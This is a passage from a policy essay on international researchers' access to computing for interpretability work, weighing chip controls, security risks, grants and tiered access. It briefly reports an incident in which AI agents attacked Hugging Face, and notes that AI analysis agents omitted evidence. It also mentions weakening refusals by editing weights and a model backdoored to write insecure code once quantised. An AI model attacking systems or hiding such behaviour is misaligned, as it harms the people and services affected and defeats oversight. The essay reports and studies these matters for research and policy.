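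Kenya has done useful testing without special legal powers. It belongs to an international network of government AI institutes that has run joint tests of open models. In November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B and found that small differences in method could change the results. In a later exercise, Kenya and other members tested two smaller models in ten languages, including Swahili, and found that the safeguards were somewhat weaker in languages other than English. All these tests were black-box and cost far less than studying activations. Speakers of the languages could also judge answers that an evaluator in Berkeley might not understand.

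### Would a few well-equipped checkers be enough?

There is a good case for relying on a few outside groups, because developers will not show their secrets to hundreds of them and few people have the skills to use that access well. One able team with full access may also find more than fifty teams with almost no access.

An investigation earlier in 2026 shows how much the quality of access matters. Greenblatt and colleagues, from Redwood Research and METR, reviewed about 1,300 very long transcripts to study an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. According to *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), the major findings emerged only after OpenAI supplied more complete data. A second team with the original, incomplete files would probably have missed these findings too.

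The investigators also used AI agents to help with the analysis, but the agents repeatedly left out evidence and made overconfident errors. Two teams that use the same model to read their transcripts may therefore miss the same evidence and make the same errors, even if they work in different countries.

If two checkers each have a 20% chance of missing a fault and their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that both miss it is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If the second checker uses the same data, code and judge as the first and makes exactly the same mistakes, the chance stays at 20%. In general, the chance that both miss it is p² + ρp(1 − p), where p is each checker's chance of a miss and ρ is the correlation between their mistakes. With p at 20% and ρ at 0.5, it is 12%.

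A second team is less likely to repeat the first team's mistakes if it uses new texts, another language, a different method or evidence that the first team never saw. Different funders and employers also help, because the two teams are then less likely to share a reason to be lenient. Working in another country does not by itself make shared mistakes less likely.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR fails on this last point. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges adds that METR has too few people and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has.

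METR's record partly answers this criticism. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version in line with its updated review. An organisation afraid to offend Anthropic would be unlikely to have published that. But METR's willingness to criticise does not give it a legal right to continued access, and other outsiders cannot correct its mistakes about evidence that only METR has seen.

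More evaluators inside the companies would help with that, particularly if they came from elsewhere. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and was in early discussions with Hugging Face in October. Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, argued that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). When a test is repeatable, a second team can catch the first team's errors.

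For the deception paper, some of the obstacles can therefore be useful. Because the Shanghai group uses a different judge, results that disagree with the paper's would be hard to interpret. But if the results agree, the finding is stronger than an exact rerun could have made it, because two unrelated judges support it. A Nairobi group that reran the paper's code on the same texts would add little once Boston had done so. It would add much more by testing whether the classifier still works when the model lies in Swahili, which for a few hundred texts would take about as much computing as the rerun.

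## Do the security reasons justify the limits?

A second opinion from Shanghai or Nairobi is worth having only if giving that team access does not create a larger danger. Governments, companies and their advisers give four security reasons for limiting access by country:

- research chips could train military or rival models;
- foreign users could steal data, code or weights;
- knowledge of a model's internals could help people misuse it;
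- expertise in AI safety is an advantage that a country should keep.

Any of these could justify guarding a company's unreleased model. They are harder to apply to research on weights that anyone can download.

### Could research chips train a military or rival model?

When BIS introduced its chip controls in October 2022, it said that China was using advanced computing to develop weapons and speed up military decisions. A processor used to study Llama's activations can also train a model for an army, and the seller cannot see how it is used after delivery.

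*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, makes a fuller case. It argues that a country that trains and runs its military models at home keeps control of them in a crisis, while one that relies on foreign providers could lose access. Computing power is also easier to control than talent or data, because chips are physical objects from a few suppliers. The paper quotes researchers at Tsinghua University who agree that AI depends on chips: "No chip, no AI." It estimates that China made only 1–4% as many AI chips as the United States in 2025, so its imports matter a great deal.

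The strength of this argument depends on how much computing is involved, and most interpretability projects use little. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (2026), on small add-on networks that help a model put its own activations into words, reports about 180–220 GPU-hours on models of up to 72 billion weights. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports 1,000–1,200 GPU-hours, excluding exploratory runs. *Context–Answer Metamodels* (2026), on forecasting a model's activations, reports roughly 1,300, including failed runs. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026), on changing a model's behaviour by adding a fixed pattern to its activations, reports about 4,000.

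Training a large model takes hundreds or thousands of times as much computing. *Olmo 3* (2025) puts the cost of training a 32-billion-weight model at $2.75 million, assuming $2 per H100-hour, which implies about 1.4 million GPU-hours. DeepSeek reported 2.788 million GPU-hours for DeepSeek-V3, according to *DeepResearchEval* (2026).

Training DeepSeek-V4-Pro would take roughly 6.5 million GPU-hours on H100s. The model uses 49 billion weights per token, according to NVIDIA, and DeepSeek trained it on more than 32 trillion tokens, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. Training takes about six operations per active weight per token, three times as many as running the model, so the total is 6 × 49 billion × 32 trillion, or about 9.4 × 10²⁴ operations. The estimate uses the same H100 rate as earlier, 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second.

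This is just under 10²⁵ operations, the threshold at which the EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) contrasts that threshold with the 10²⁶ operations in the American Diffusion Rule, which has since been withdrawn.

| Work | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Networks that describe activations | 180–220 |
| Comparison of transcoders | 1,000–1,200 |
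| Forecasting activations | 1,300 |
| Steering models of up to 70 billion weights | 4,000 |
| Training Olmo 3, 32 billion weights | 1.4 million |
| Training DeepSeek-V3, 671 billion weights | 2.8 million |
| Training DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 1.6 trillion weights | About 6.5 million |
| Training a model with 10²⁶ operations | About 69 million |

The projects used different processors, some several times faster than others, but the gap is so wide that this hardly matters. The steering project used about 1/1,600 of the computing estimated for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. That many processors would use up a British award of 10,000 GPU-hours in nine seconds.

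A few interpretability projects are much larger. For Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders, Google DeepMind (2024) used about 15% of the computing that had gone into training Gemma 2 9B. Google trained that model on 8 trillion tokens, so the same estimation method gives roughly 45,000 GPU-hours for Gemma Scope. For its successor, Google DeepMind (2025) stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained over 1 trillion weights. A university that wanted to match this would need so much computing that it would be reasonable to ask what else it could be used for.

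An army could also use a small allocation without training a model from scratch. Sixteen H100s can run Llama 3.1 405B for a military planner as well as for a student, and adapting an existing model takes far less computing than training one. A small allocation would add almost nothing to the roughly 2 million H100-equivalents already in China, but it would matter more in an embargoed country with very little hardware.

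How much a host can see depends on the arrangement. NDIF accepts only known operations on models that its staff have loaded. On a supercomputer, users run their own programs, and training a sparse autoencoder can look much like adapting a model for another purpose. The host can still cap their hours, and it would notice someone using hundreds of processors for months. After a sale, the supplier cannot see what the buyer does. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) argues that rivals who share a system can more easily detect each other's progress towards a dangerous capability. This is plausible, but the paper does not test it.

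The fear of military use therefore supports controls on large sales and large rentals. The November rule's threshold of about 760 H100s looks sensible by this measure, because that many could supply 6.7 million GPU-hours in a year, close to the estimate for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A single eight-processor server in São Paulo would need 93 years to reach that estimate. Requiring a licence for that server makes sense only as a precaution against smugglers who place many small orders.

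The security reasons do little to justify refusing foreign researchers capped time on a supervised machine. That would change if developers learned to train a dangerous model in a few thousand GPU-hours, or if investigators found people pooling small research awards to train one.

### Could foreign users steal data, code or weights?

A frontier model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, yet its weights fit on a few disks. A thief who copies them has the whole product, and the owner cannot undo the theft. In 2024 Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND listed 38 distinct ways to attack a developer's weights.

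Llama and DeepSeek models are public, so nobody needs to steal them, but a thief who broke into a machine that holds only public models could still take other researchers' unpublished data, code and passwords. In May 2020, intruders used stolen logins to break into supercomputers in several European countries, and some centres shut their machines down. Admitting fewer remote users would leave fewer logins to steal, but a rule about where applicants work does not stop insiders or someone using an approved applicant's password. Linwei Ding, whom US prosecutors charged in 2024 with stealing AI trade secrets from Google, worked for the company in California.

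An account on a supercomputer lets people run their own programs on a machine that holds other people's files. A remote service can expose much less by sending back only the results that users save. Bau proposed protecting closed models this way. NDIF would limit downloads so tightly that copying a very large model would use all users' combined bandwidth for many months or years, and the host would probably notice. A closed model with 1 trillion weights, at 2 bytes each, takes up 2,000 GB. If the host let out 1 GB a day, copying the model would take about five and a half years.

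*Reading Between the Dots* (2026) suggests that researchers could do serious work under such a limit. In it, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks asked two open-weight Chinese models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, for sums such as the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon. They put meaningless filler, such as dots or counting, between the question and the answer. Counting raised Kimi K2's accuracy from 27% to 36%, although the model wrote out no working.

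The researchers found the reason in the activations at the filler, where they could read the two numbers and, when the model was right, their sum. When they copied DeepSeek V3's stored activations at the filler from one question into another, the model's output shifted towards the first question's answer. A method that needed no labelled examples, with Claude interpreting the readings, recovered the hidden values in 82–94% of cases across four kinds of task. Detecting a concealed plan could be much harder, because all the tasks had a hidden step that could be named in a word or number, and neither model was trying to hide anything.

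The project saved about 1 TB of activations, more than the 840 GB of compressed weights for both models. The final results were less than 5 GB. At 1 GB a day, the raw activations would take almost three years to download and the results about five days. The team could therefore have worked within the limit by analyzing the activations where the model ran and downloading only the results.

Limits on how much data researchers can download protect a model's weights better than they protect smaller secrets. The length of a single list of activations reveals how wide a layer is, and Anthropic withholds details of its models' architecture even when METR publishes its findings. So a developer that gives outsiders access to a closed model has good reason to vet them, wherever they live.

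The risk of theft justifies vetting people who log in to machines that also hold unreleased weights or sensitive data, but not keeping a student in Jakarta off a results-only service that hosts public models. Bau's limits are only planned, so the most useful evidence would be a trial in which skilled attackers try to extract a hosted model. If they succeeded, excluding users the host cannot vet would be easier to defend.

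### Could interpretability help people misuse a model?

Research that identifies the mechanism behind a model's refusals could also help others disable it. Published work has shown that people with the weights can weaken refusals by changing a model's internals. The consequences could be serious, because AI systems now beat PhD-level experts on some tests of biological and chemical misuse, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Nobody can recall weights once they are public, and the document, written by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, describes the safeguards on downloadable models as relatively easy to remove.

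Interpretability research could also make models more capable. In 2022 Fu and colleagues at Stanford used tests inspired by interpretability research to design an alternative to part of the transformer. Bucknall and colleagues give an example from elsewhere in AI safety, where training models on human feedback made them safer but also improved their performance.

These risks come from knowledge and weights, which cross borders freely. Limits on hardware could help if misuse required a lot of it, but Brauer and colleagues ran all their experiments on one workstation with three or four H200s. Renting four of these processors at $4 an hour each costs $16 an hour. Someone who wants to remove a model's safeguards can rent them, choose a smaller model or download a copy that another person has already altered. Refusing that person an account at a public computing centre would stop them only if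 they could not afford to rent processors and were set on using a very large model.

A hosted service is a poor tool for this kind of misuse. Users cannot take an altered model out of NDIF, and the operator can close their accounts. A researcher who cannot use the service and rents a server instead works with much less supervision.

Measures taken before release offer better protection. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* recommends testing what a model could do if someone deliberately retrained it for harm. It also recommends filtering dangerous material out of the training data, which it considers currently the hardest safeguard to remove afterwards. If the tests go badly, the developer can keep the weights private. The US government accepts some of the risk of openness, since its July 2025 AI Action Plan encourages developers to release open-weight models.

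The danger of misuse is therefore a reason to be cautious about publishing a very capable model or the details of a new attack. National limits on research computing currently do almost nothing to reduce that danger. They would be more useful if developers invented safeguards that took thousands of processors to remove, because scarce hardware would then be an obstacle to misuse.

### Is safety expertise an advantage worth guarding?

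Phillips-Robins and colleagues want democracies to stay ahead in AI partly for the sake of safety. Citing Chernobyl, they argue that authoritarian governments are more likely to suppress bad news and so to cause a catastrophic accident. They also think that a close race tempts everyone to cut corners, and that a clear lead would give democracies time to be careful.

Safety expertise can be part of such a lead. An army will not rely on a model that behaves unpredictably, so a country that teaches its rival to make models dependable may help the rival use them in weapons sooner. Bucknall and colleagues recognise that safety research can make a system more suitable for deployment, and that a leading country may not want a competitor to catch up. The 2025 AI Action Plan, which aims for American dominance in AI, also calls for investment in interpretability.

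The opposing argument starts from the fact that a rival's accident can harm everyone. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. American superiority would have offered little protection if a Soviet weapon had gone off by mistake. Bucknall and colleagues point out that the designs were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

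*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) challenges the idea that racing improves safety at all. If the United States goads China into a race, the United States could lose or provoke a conflict that turns nuclear. A lead gives a country time to be careful only if its rival does not respond by speeding up.

Shared expertise could also fill a practical gap. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), leaders in both countries have expressed concern about losing control of AI. Chinese laboratories knew about Western practices for testing dangerous capabilities but had not adopted them systematically.

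The disagreement is over whether a particular method reduces the danger from a rival's system more than it increases the rival's power. Nobody has good measurements of either effect for interpretability. Barez and colleagues consider its contribution to safety largely untested, and there are few examples of it improving capabilities. A government that treats interpretability as a strategic asset may be guarding something of little military value, but the benefit of sharing it is also uncertain.

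### What rivals could safely share

Bucknall and colleagues tried to make this choice more precise. They considered four areas of technical AI safety and judged how far cooperation in each might create four kinds of risk:

| Area | Advancing AI capabilities generally | Helping a rival to catch up | Exposing sensitive information | Giving a rival a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
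| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Verification here means confirming a claim about an AI system or its hardware, such as how much computing a training run used. Its main dangers are that inspectors might learn too much about a data centre, or that one side might hide a flaw in the tools that lets it fake compliance. Developing the tools in public would make such a flaw easier to find. Protocols, such as shared rules for reporting accidents, mostly contain what everyone already knows.

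Infrastructure gets the highest risk ratings because processors have many uses and a partner could tamper with shared systems. Evaluations can require secret knowledge, for example about weapons. Bucknall and colleagues therefore consider verification and protocols easier places to start, but they do not advise against cooperating on infrastructure or evaluations. The ratings are informed judgements, and none of the 22 authors lists a Chinese institution.

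They do not rate interpretability, but their reasoning suggests that its two parts carry different risks. Exchanging methods and findings about a public model exposes little, because both sides already have the weights. Sharing the computer used to study the model carries the moderate risks of sharing infrastructure. A government could therefore encourage joint papers with Chinese researchers and still refuse to connect its main supercomputer to theirs.

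American and Chinese academics already work together on AI safety. Bucknall and colleagues report that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most frequent foreign partner of American researchers in the field, although most American work in the field has no foreign co-author.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus* goes further than earlier proposals and describes research on managing AI's risks as often an "area of mutual interest", at least outside sensitive intellectual property. Its contributors include staff of Alibaba, ByteDance, OpenAI, Anthropic and Huawei, which is on the US Entity List. People from the EU's AI Office and from official bodies in China, Britain and Japan also took part, but the list of contributors names no US government agency. The document records these experts' opinions, and people who doubt the value of cooperation were less likely to attend.

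*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that the United States, China and others invest in shared research infrastructure. It also proposes tracking chips and AI research, so researchers who gain access to computing might lose some privacy.

Official positions are mixed. China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development, but China is now drafting its own export controls. The United States renewed its science agreement with China in December 2024 but limited it to basic research and excluded critical and emerging technologies. EU governments agreed in May 2024 that universities should assess the risks of each partnership without singling out particular countries. Assessing each partnership suits interpretability research better than a national ban, because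 a joint paper on Llama carries very different risks from a joint project on an unreleased model.

Keeping a lead is a reason to protect unpublished methods and the largest clusters, but not to exclude researchers in Brazil, India or Indonesia. All three countries elect their governments, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues themselves propose joint safety research among democracies. Excluding Chinese researchers from hosted computing would deny them some practice, but they could still read the published results, and China has enough hardware for them to practise at home. Brauer and colleagues, who work at American institutions, put their code online, so DeepSeek and Moonshot can use it to examine their own models. The case for secrecy would be much stronger if an interpretability discovery let a developer build a far more capable model. If a shared method caught a dangerous fault in a rival's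 model before release, governments would have a concrete reason to share more.

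## What would let researchers in more countries take part?

Location is a poor security test for research on public models, so computing programmes could admit more foreign researchers without much extra risk. Someone would still have to pay for the processors and choose whom to admit. Some ways around the country rules already exist, and campaigners and governments have proposed others.

### Working through a sponsor

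A lecturer in Nairobi can use an American machine today if someone at a US university leads the project and opens an ACCESS account for them, or counts as their "collaborator" for NDIF. American taxpayers cover the cost. The US sponsor decides first whether to admit the lecturer, often by answering or ignoring an e-mail, and then the programme decides. NAIRR does not allow this arrangement because all its users must work through a US organisation.

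The lecturer's topic then has to interest the sponsor, because an ACCESS lead must share in the research. Few people will volunteer to host work that challenges their own results. The lecturer also has to fit the sponsor's timetable, and the work may stop halfway if the sponsor changes jobs or loses interest.

Grants can create the same dependence. In the British-led Alignment Project, the funders pay only the lead researcher's organisation, which then pays any outside collaborators, according to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). That organisation bears the risk if a collaborator causes trouble, so it has a reason to choose people it already knows. If the lead researcher moves to another university, the funding agreement ends.

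Credit is another problem, with some evidence from health research. Hedt-Gauthier and colleagues (2019) examined 7,100 papers on health in sub-Saharan Africa. Researchers from the country under study were first authors on 52.9% of them, but on only 23.0% of those with a co-author from a leading US university. The American partners may have designed and led many of those studies, so the gap does not prove unfairness. An interpretability researcher who needs sixteen processors may have less to bargain with than African health researchers, who provide access to patients and local data that their partners need.

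Partners can reduce these risks by agreeing before they start on authorship and how long the account will last. Programmes could also let a university department or scientific society act as sponsor, so that access would not depend on one person.

### Grants that cross borders

A grant lets researchers lead their own work and rent processors wherever they can. The Alignment Project is the main public example in AI safety. The UK AI Security Institute launched it in July 2025 to fund research, including interpretability, on making AI systems act as people intend. It started with about £15 million, and Tech.eu's *UK's AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025) reported a further offer of £5 million in Amazon cloud credits.

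By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Other backers include the Canadian and Australian governments, Microsoft, Anthropic and several philanthropic funds.

Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million. The Amazon credits would buy about 1.7 million GPU-hours at $4 each. If 60 projects shared them equally, each would get about 28,000, nearly three times the small British award. Amazon's prices may be higher, and a mathematics project may need no GPUs.

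The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* sets no nationality rule for funding. It allows applications from universities that can receive money from their own country's research funder, as well as from registered non-profits and some companies. A lecturer at the University of Nairobi should therefore qualify. The project lead must have an employment contract with the organisation for the whole project, so most doctoral students can take part only as collaborators.

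Some of the financial conditions are hard on poorer institutions:

- The fund normally pays monthly in arrears, so the university has to cover the first bills itself. It makes one advance payment in exceptional cases.
- It does not pay for training, because it expects teams to have the necessary skills already.
- It does not pay for equipment meant mainly for use after the project, which would rule out most servers.

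Cloud credits help with the first condition, because the university does not have to spend its own money on processors and wait to get it back.

Institute staff help shortlisted applicants improve their proposals, and a separate panel assesses the final versions. Each funder may also apply its own criteria. The first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, at most 7.5% of the total.

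The winning projects came from eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, which does not name the countries or give each one's share. Applicants in the other 34 countries won nothing. If most of these countries sent only one or two applications, chance could explain much of this. But the reviewers looked for a strong track record, which favours places that already have research groups. The institute described three projects, all at North American organisations: LawZero in Montreal, a team led from Yale and MIT, and Stanford. Six of the fund's seven expert advisers also work at organisations in the United States or Canada.

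The government promised a second round for summer 2026. By August, the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* said applications were closed and a similar programme in 2026 was "unlikely", though the institute expected to offer other academic grants. This route removes the residence rule and the cost for winners, but researchers ready to start now have no open call to enter.

### Sharing machines between countries

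Countries could also open their computing programmes to one another's researchers. In January 2024 Britain and Canada signed a memorandum to explore sharing computing capacity for AI. But AIRR's October 2026 rules still require the project lead to work for a British organisation.

One obstacle is that even rich countries feel short of processors. Nagar and Eaves (2025) estimated in *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* that NAIRR's total computing capacity was equivalent to about 5,000 H100s, probably too little for American researchers alone. Swapping computing time also helps only countries that have something to offer. Japan can trade time on Fugaku for time on a European machine, but Kenya has no comparable machine.

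Europe has gone furthest in sharing supercomputers across borders. *Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025) traces this back to PRACE, a partnership established in 2010 that let researchers use supercomputers in other European countries. EuroHPC, with a budget of about €7 billion for 2021–2027, now does this on a larger scale and is free for academic users. Research groups in Armenia or Tunisia can apply to use some of its machines without a sponsor.

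EuroHPC's cooperation beyond its member and associated countries is much narrower. It supports HANAMI, a project with Japan on climate, medicine and materials, and GANANA, a project with India on weather, natural hazards and the life sciences. Neither project is meant for research on language models.

INCITE, an American programme that awards time on the Department of Energy's largest supercomputers, has long accepted proposals from researchers based abroad. It selects projects by merit and does not require the lead researcher to live in the United States. Smaller programmes could do the same with part of their computing time. INCITE itself chooses projects that need an exceptionally large machine, so a patching study on sixteen processors would be far too small. The laboratories that run the machines also vet foreign users.

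### An international facility

Some campaigners want a new institution instead. *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (Global Digital Justice Forum and Global South Alliance, July 2026) called for a "CERN for AI", named after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. A central hub would coordinate a network of research centres and give researchers from developing countries access to computing. The African policy organisation CIPESA also published the proposal.

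A facility used only for interpretability could be quite cheap. Keeping Llama 3.1 405B and Kimi K3 loaded all year would take about 40 H100s, or 350,400 GPU-hours. At $4 per GPU-hour, this would cost $1.4 million, or about $70,000 each if twenty countries split it. Staff would add a good deal to the cost, and heavy jobs such as training sparse autoencoders would need more GPUs.

*Compute as Power* (Connerly, 2026) reports on a meeting at Duke University where speakers proposed that countries pool their computing. A pool would need rules on membership, contributions, shares of time, priorities and disputes, and agreeing on them may be harder than finding the money. Without such rules, the largest contributors could control who gets access, and smaller members would still depend on other countries.

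An international facility can replace many national rules with one common rule, but its members may still exclude a country. CERN, for example, gives each member state one vote, although richer members pay more. In November 2024 it ended its cooperation with Russia over the war in Ukraine, cutting off several hundred scientists.

### What governments have promised and delivered

In February 2026, 90 countries, including the United States, China, India, Kenya and Indonesia, endorsed the declaration of the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, as did the EU and a UN agency. In the text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), they recognised the importance of affordable access to AI resources and "take note" of a voluntary, non-binding charter on the subject and a voluntary network through which scientific institutions could "pool AI research capabilities". The declaration includes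 no promise of processors or GPU-hours and does not change any country's admission rules.

At the summit, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a $3 billion fund to help developing countries with skills, data and affordable computing power, according to UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026). Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building* describes an earlier UN report that suggested ways to raise money from voluntary sources, including bonds and debt relief tied to spending on AI.

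At the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July, Guterres made capacity one of his four priorities, according to IISD. *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), from the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, still called the fund "proposed".

Development agencies have moved a little further in Africa. *UNDP and GSMA Partner on African AI* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that the UN Development Programme (UNDP) signed a partnership in October with GSMA, the mobile operators' association, and that access to computing is one of its stated priorities. *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that UNDP and the African Development Bank were also starting to carry out their "AI 10 Billion" initiative in five countries. These programmes are mainly about economic development, so an interpretability group would have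 to compete with start-ups and public services.

No UN body yet appears to run a service where individual researchers can apply for GPU-hours. Among developing countries, India has recently provided the most substantial computing access. Its national AI mission has made more than 38,000 processors available at subsidised prices, but for users in India.

### Access in tiers

Another route is structured access, which sets what a researcher may do with a model that someone else hosts. In *Structured access for third-party research on frontier AI models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) proposed that developers give outside researchers the minimum access their work needs, so that frontier models could be studied without the weights spreading. A researcher who tests a model's answers needs only black-box access, but one who repeats the Louvre experiment needs white-box access to the model's internals.

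Hosts could combine this idea with different checks for different models.

Users of small open models don't need to be checked, because anyone can download the models and run them on a gaming graphics card. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, already lets people study such models without a check. Visitors can look up a feature, see which texts activate it, and strengthen it to see how the model's answers change.

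Hosts of **large open models** should check users' identities, mainly to share scarce processors fairly and close misused accounts. NDIF already has most of what it needs to do this, since its users log in with university credentials. The eduGAIN system links university logins in more than 70 countries, so a host could confirm that someone works at a foreign university without asking an American to vouch for them. Independent researchers would need another way to prove who they are. NDIF's American affiliation rule is a condition of its funding, so it would need money from elsewhere to pay for users who don't meet that rule.

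Identity checks can reintroduce country restrictions. Since April 2025, OpenAI has asked some API customers to verify their organisation with a government identity document before they use its more advanced models. It accepts documents only from countries where it offers the API. A Chinese researcher living in Munich could therefore be unable to verify with a Chinese passport, even though OpenAI offers the API in Germany.

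Outside access to **closed models** requires supervision, because a careless or dishonest user could expose the developer's secrets. The closest working examples of supervised access are METR's staff inside Anthropic and the British institute's agreements with developers. In both cases the developer agrees to admit a few chosen evaluators. No leading developer appears to offer white-box access to academics in general.

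Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) recommended that an independent body run the programme that gives outside researchers access, which would stop developers from turning away researchers likely to criticise them. *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), from the London security think tank RUSI, examined how to protect closed models while outsiders evaluate them.

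Supervised access can work across borders in other fields. Germany's Institute for Employment Research holds confidential records on millions of workers, and approved researchers can analyse them from secure workstations at universities in several other countries. The institute checks the results before releasing them. A developer could set up similar workstations in Nairobi or São Paulo and keep the weights on its own servers. The developer would still need to obey sanctions, and a government order like the June letter to Anthropic could close the workstations overnight.

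### Making the research cheaper

Researchers need less permission when they need less hardware, so developers and research groups can help by publishing the expensive parts of their work. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2, released in December 2025, provides sparse autoencoders and related tools, already trained at Google's expense, for Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion weights. The largest of these models takes 54 GB at 2 bytes per weight, so it fits on one 80 GB processor, and the version with 4 billion weights fits on a gaming card.

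Neuronpedia lets researchers run some experiments in a web browser. In May 2025 Anthropic released software that traces which features led a model to its answer, and Neuronpedia made it available for small models such as Gemma 2 2B. A student with a cheap laptop can therefore learn a method that would otherwise take thousands of GPU-hours to set up. But they can only study the models and layers that someone else has prepared, and most of these models are small.

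Researchers who study large models could also publish the models' activations, as in the imaginary deception study. But outsiders cannot use such a file to change an activation and see what happens.

### Do findings from small models carry over?

These savings matter most if small models work like large ones. Tigges and colleagues (2024) tested this on models from 70 million to 2.8 billion weights, with simple tasks such as working out which person a sentence refers to. The models generally solved a task with the same kind of procedure at every size, even when different components carried it out. The result is encouraging, but the largest model tested is a thousandth the size of Kimi K3.

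Lieberum and colleagues (2023) at DeepMind applied methods developed on small models to Chinchilla, which has 70 billion weights, to find out how it answers multiple-choice questions. The methods still worked at this size and located the components that picked the right letter. But the team's explanation of what those components did was only partly right, because it worked less well when the researchers replaced the usual A, B, C and D with random letters.

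Some results depend on model size. Marks and Tegmark (2023) studied how Llama 2 models represent whether a statement is true, and found that the pattern for truth held across more kinds of statement in the larger models. A lie detector that fails on a small model might therefore work on a large one, and a researcher with only the small model could give up too early. Other results can hold in small models too. The Harvard team that repeated Anthropic's experiment on inserted concepts got a success rate similar to Anthropic's from a model with 8 billion weights.

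Compression gives the researcher the right model in a slightly altered form. Wang and colleagues (2025) compared how models recalled and combined facts before and after several kinds of rounding. Rounding sometimes changed the results substantially, and the direction of the change depended on the rounding method and the test. Egashira and colleagues (2024) at ETH Zurich showed that an attacker can build a model that behaves well at full precision but writes insecure code once a user rounds it. A group that inspects only one version could therefore miss dangerous behavior in the other.

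Small and compressed models are therefore good for learning methods and finding ideas, but researchers need to test a claim about a large model on that model at its original precision. The test can be short, and once the code works, one patching search on Llama 3.1 405B costs about $112.

### Which route suits whom

| Route | Who pays | Who decides on admission | What it removes | What it leaves |
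|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsorship | Taxpayers in the sponsor's country | The sponsor, then the programme | The location rule at ACCESS and NDIF | NAIRR's rule, US restriction lists, dependence on one person |
| Cross-border grants | Governments, companies and charities | The funders and their reviewers | Residence rules and cost | The need for an employer, strong competition, gaps between calls |
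| Pooled computing | Member governments | The members | Location rules between members | Exclusion of non-members |
| Tiered access | The host or the developer | The host, the developer or an independent body | Country tests, if an identity check replaces them | Sanctions, government orders, the developer's veto |
| Published tools and small models | Whoever trained them | Nobody, apart from licence terms | The need for large hardware | Questions that only a large model can answer |

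The option in the last row is the best starting point for the lecturer in Nairobi because it requires no one's approval. They could develop a method on a small Gemma model, then spend about $500 to rent sixteen processors for eight hours and test it on Llama 3.1 405B. A good result would make it easier to attract a sponsor, who could provide months of access instead of a day. It would also strengthen a grant application, and a grant is the better option if the lecturer wants to choose the topic and lead the work. A student in Jakarta could do the same but would probably need an employed colleague to apply for the grant.

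If NDIF or a similar service replaced its affiliation rule with an identity check, that would help this researcher more than any other single change. They could then move their experiment from the small model to the large one without renting anything.

A government that wants its own experts has to keep them for years. The first few can train through sponsorship, but some will take jobs in the sponsor's country. The Alignment Project does not pay for training. The government would therefore have to fund permanent posts itself, preferably at a university where the experts can teach others.

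Computing for a small team costs much less than a national supercomputer. Five researchers who each used 10,000 GPU-hours a year would spend a total of $200,000 a year at $4 an hour. A server with eight H100s would provide up to 70,080 GPU-hours a year, but its 640 GB of memory could not hold Llama 3.1 405B at full precision, and buyers in Indonesia or Brazil would need a US licence. Renting is more flexible, but Davies and Vipra warn that paying for commercial cloud time may simply subsidise the dominant companies, and leaves the country dependent on foreign suppliers. Sharing a regional pool of computing would give the country some say over the rules, if its neighbours were willing to join.

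Even a government that spends heavily on processors would still need access to closed models. It would have to negotiate with developers, as Britain has done, or ask a government that already has access to include its experts in a joint evaluation. Either request would be easier to make if it had a team that had already published good work on open models.
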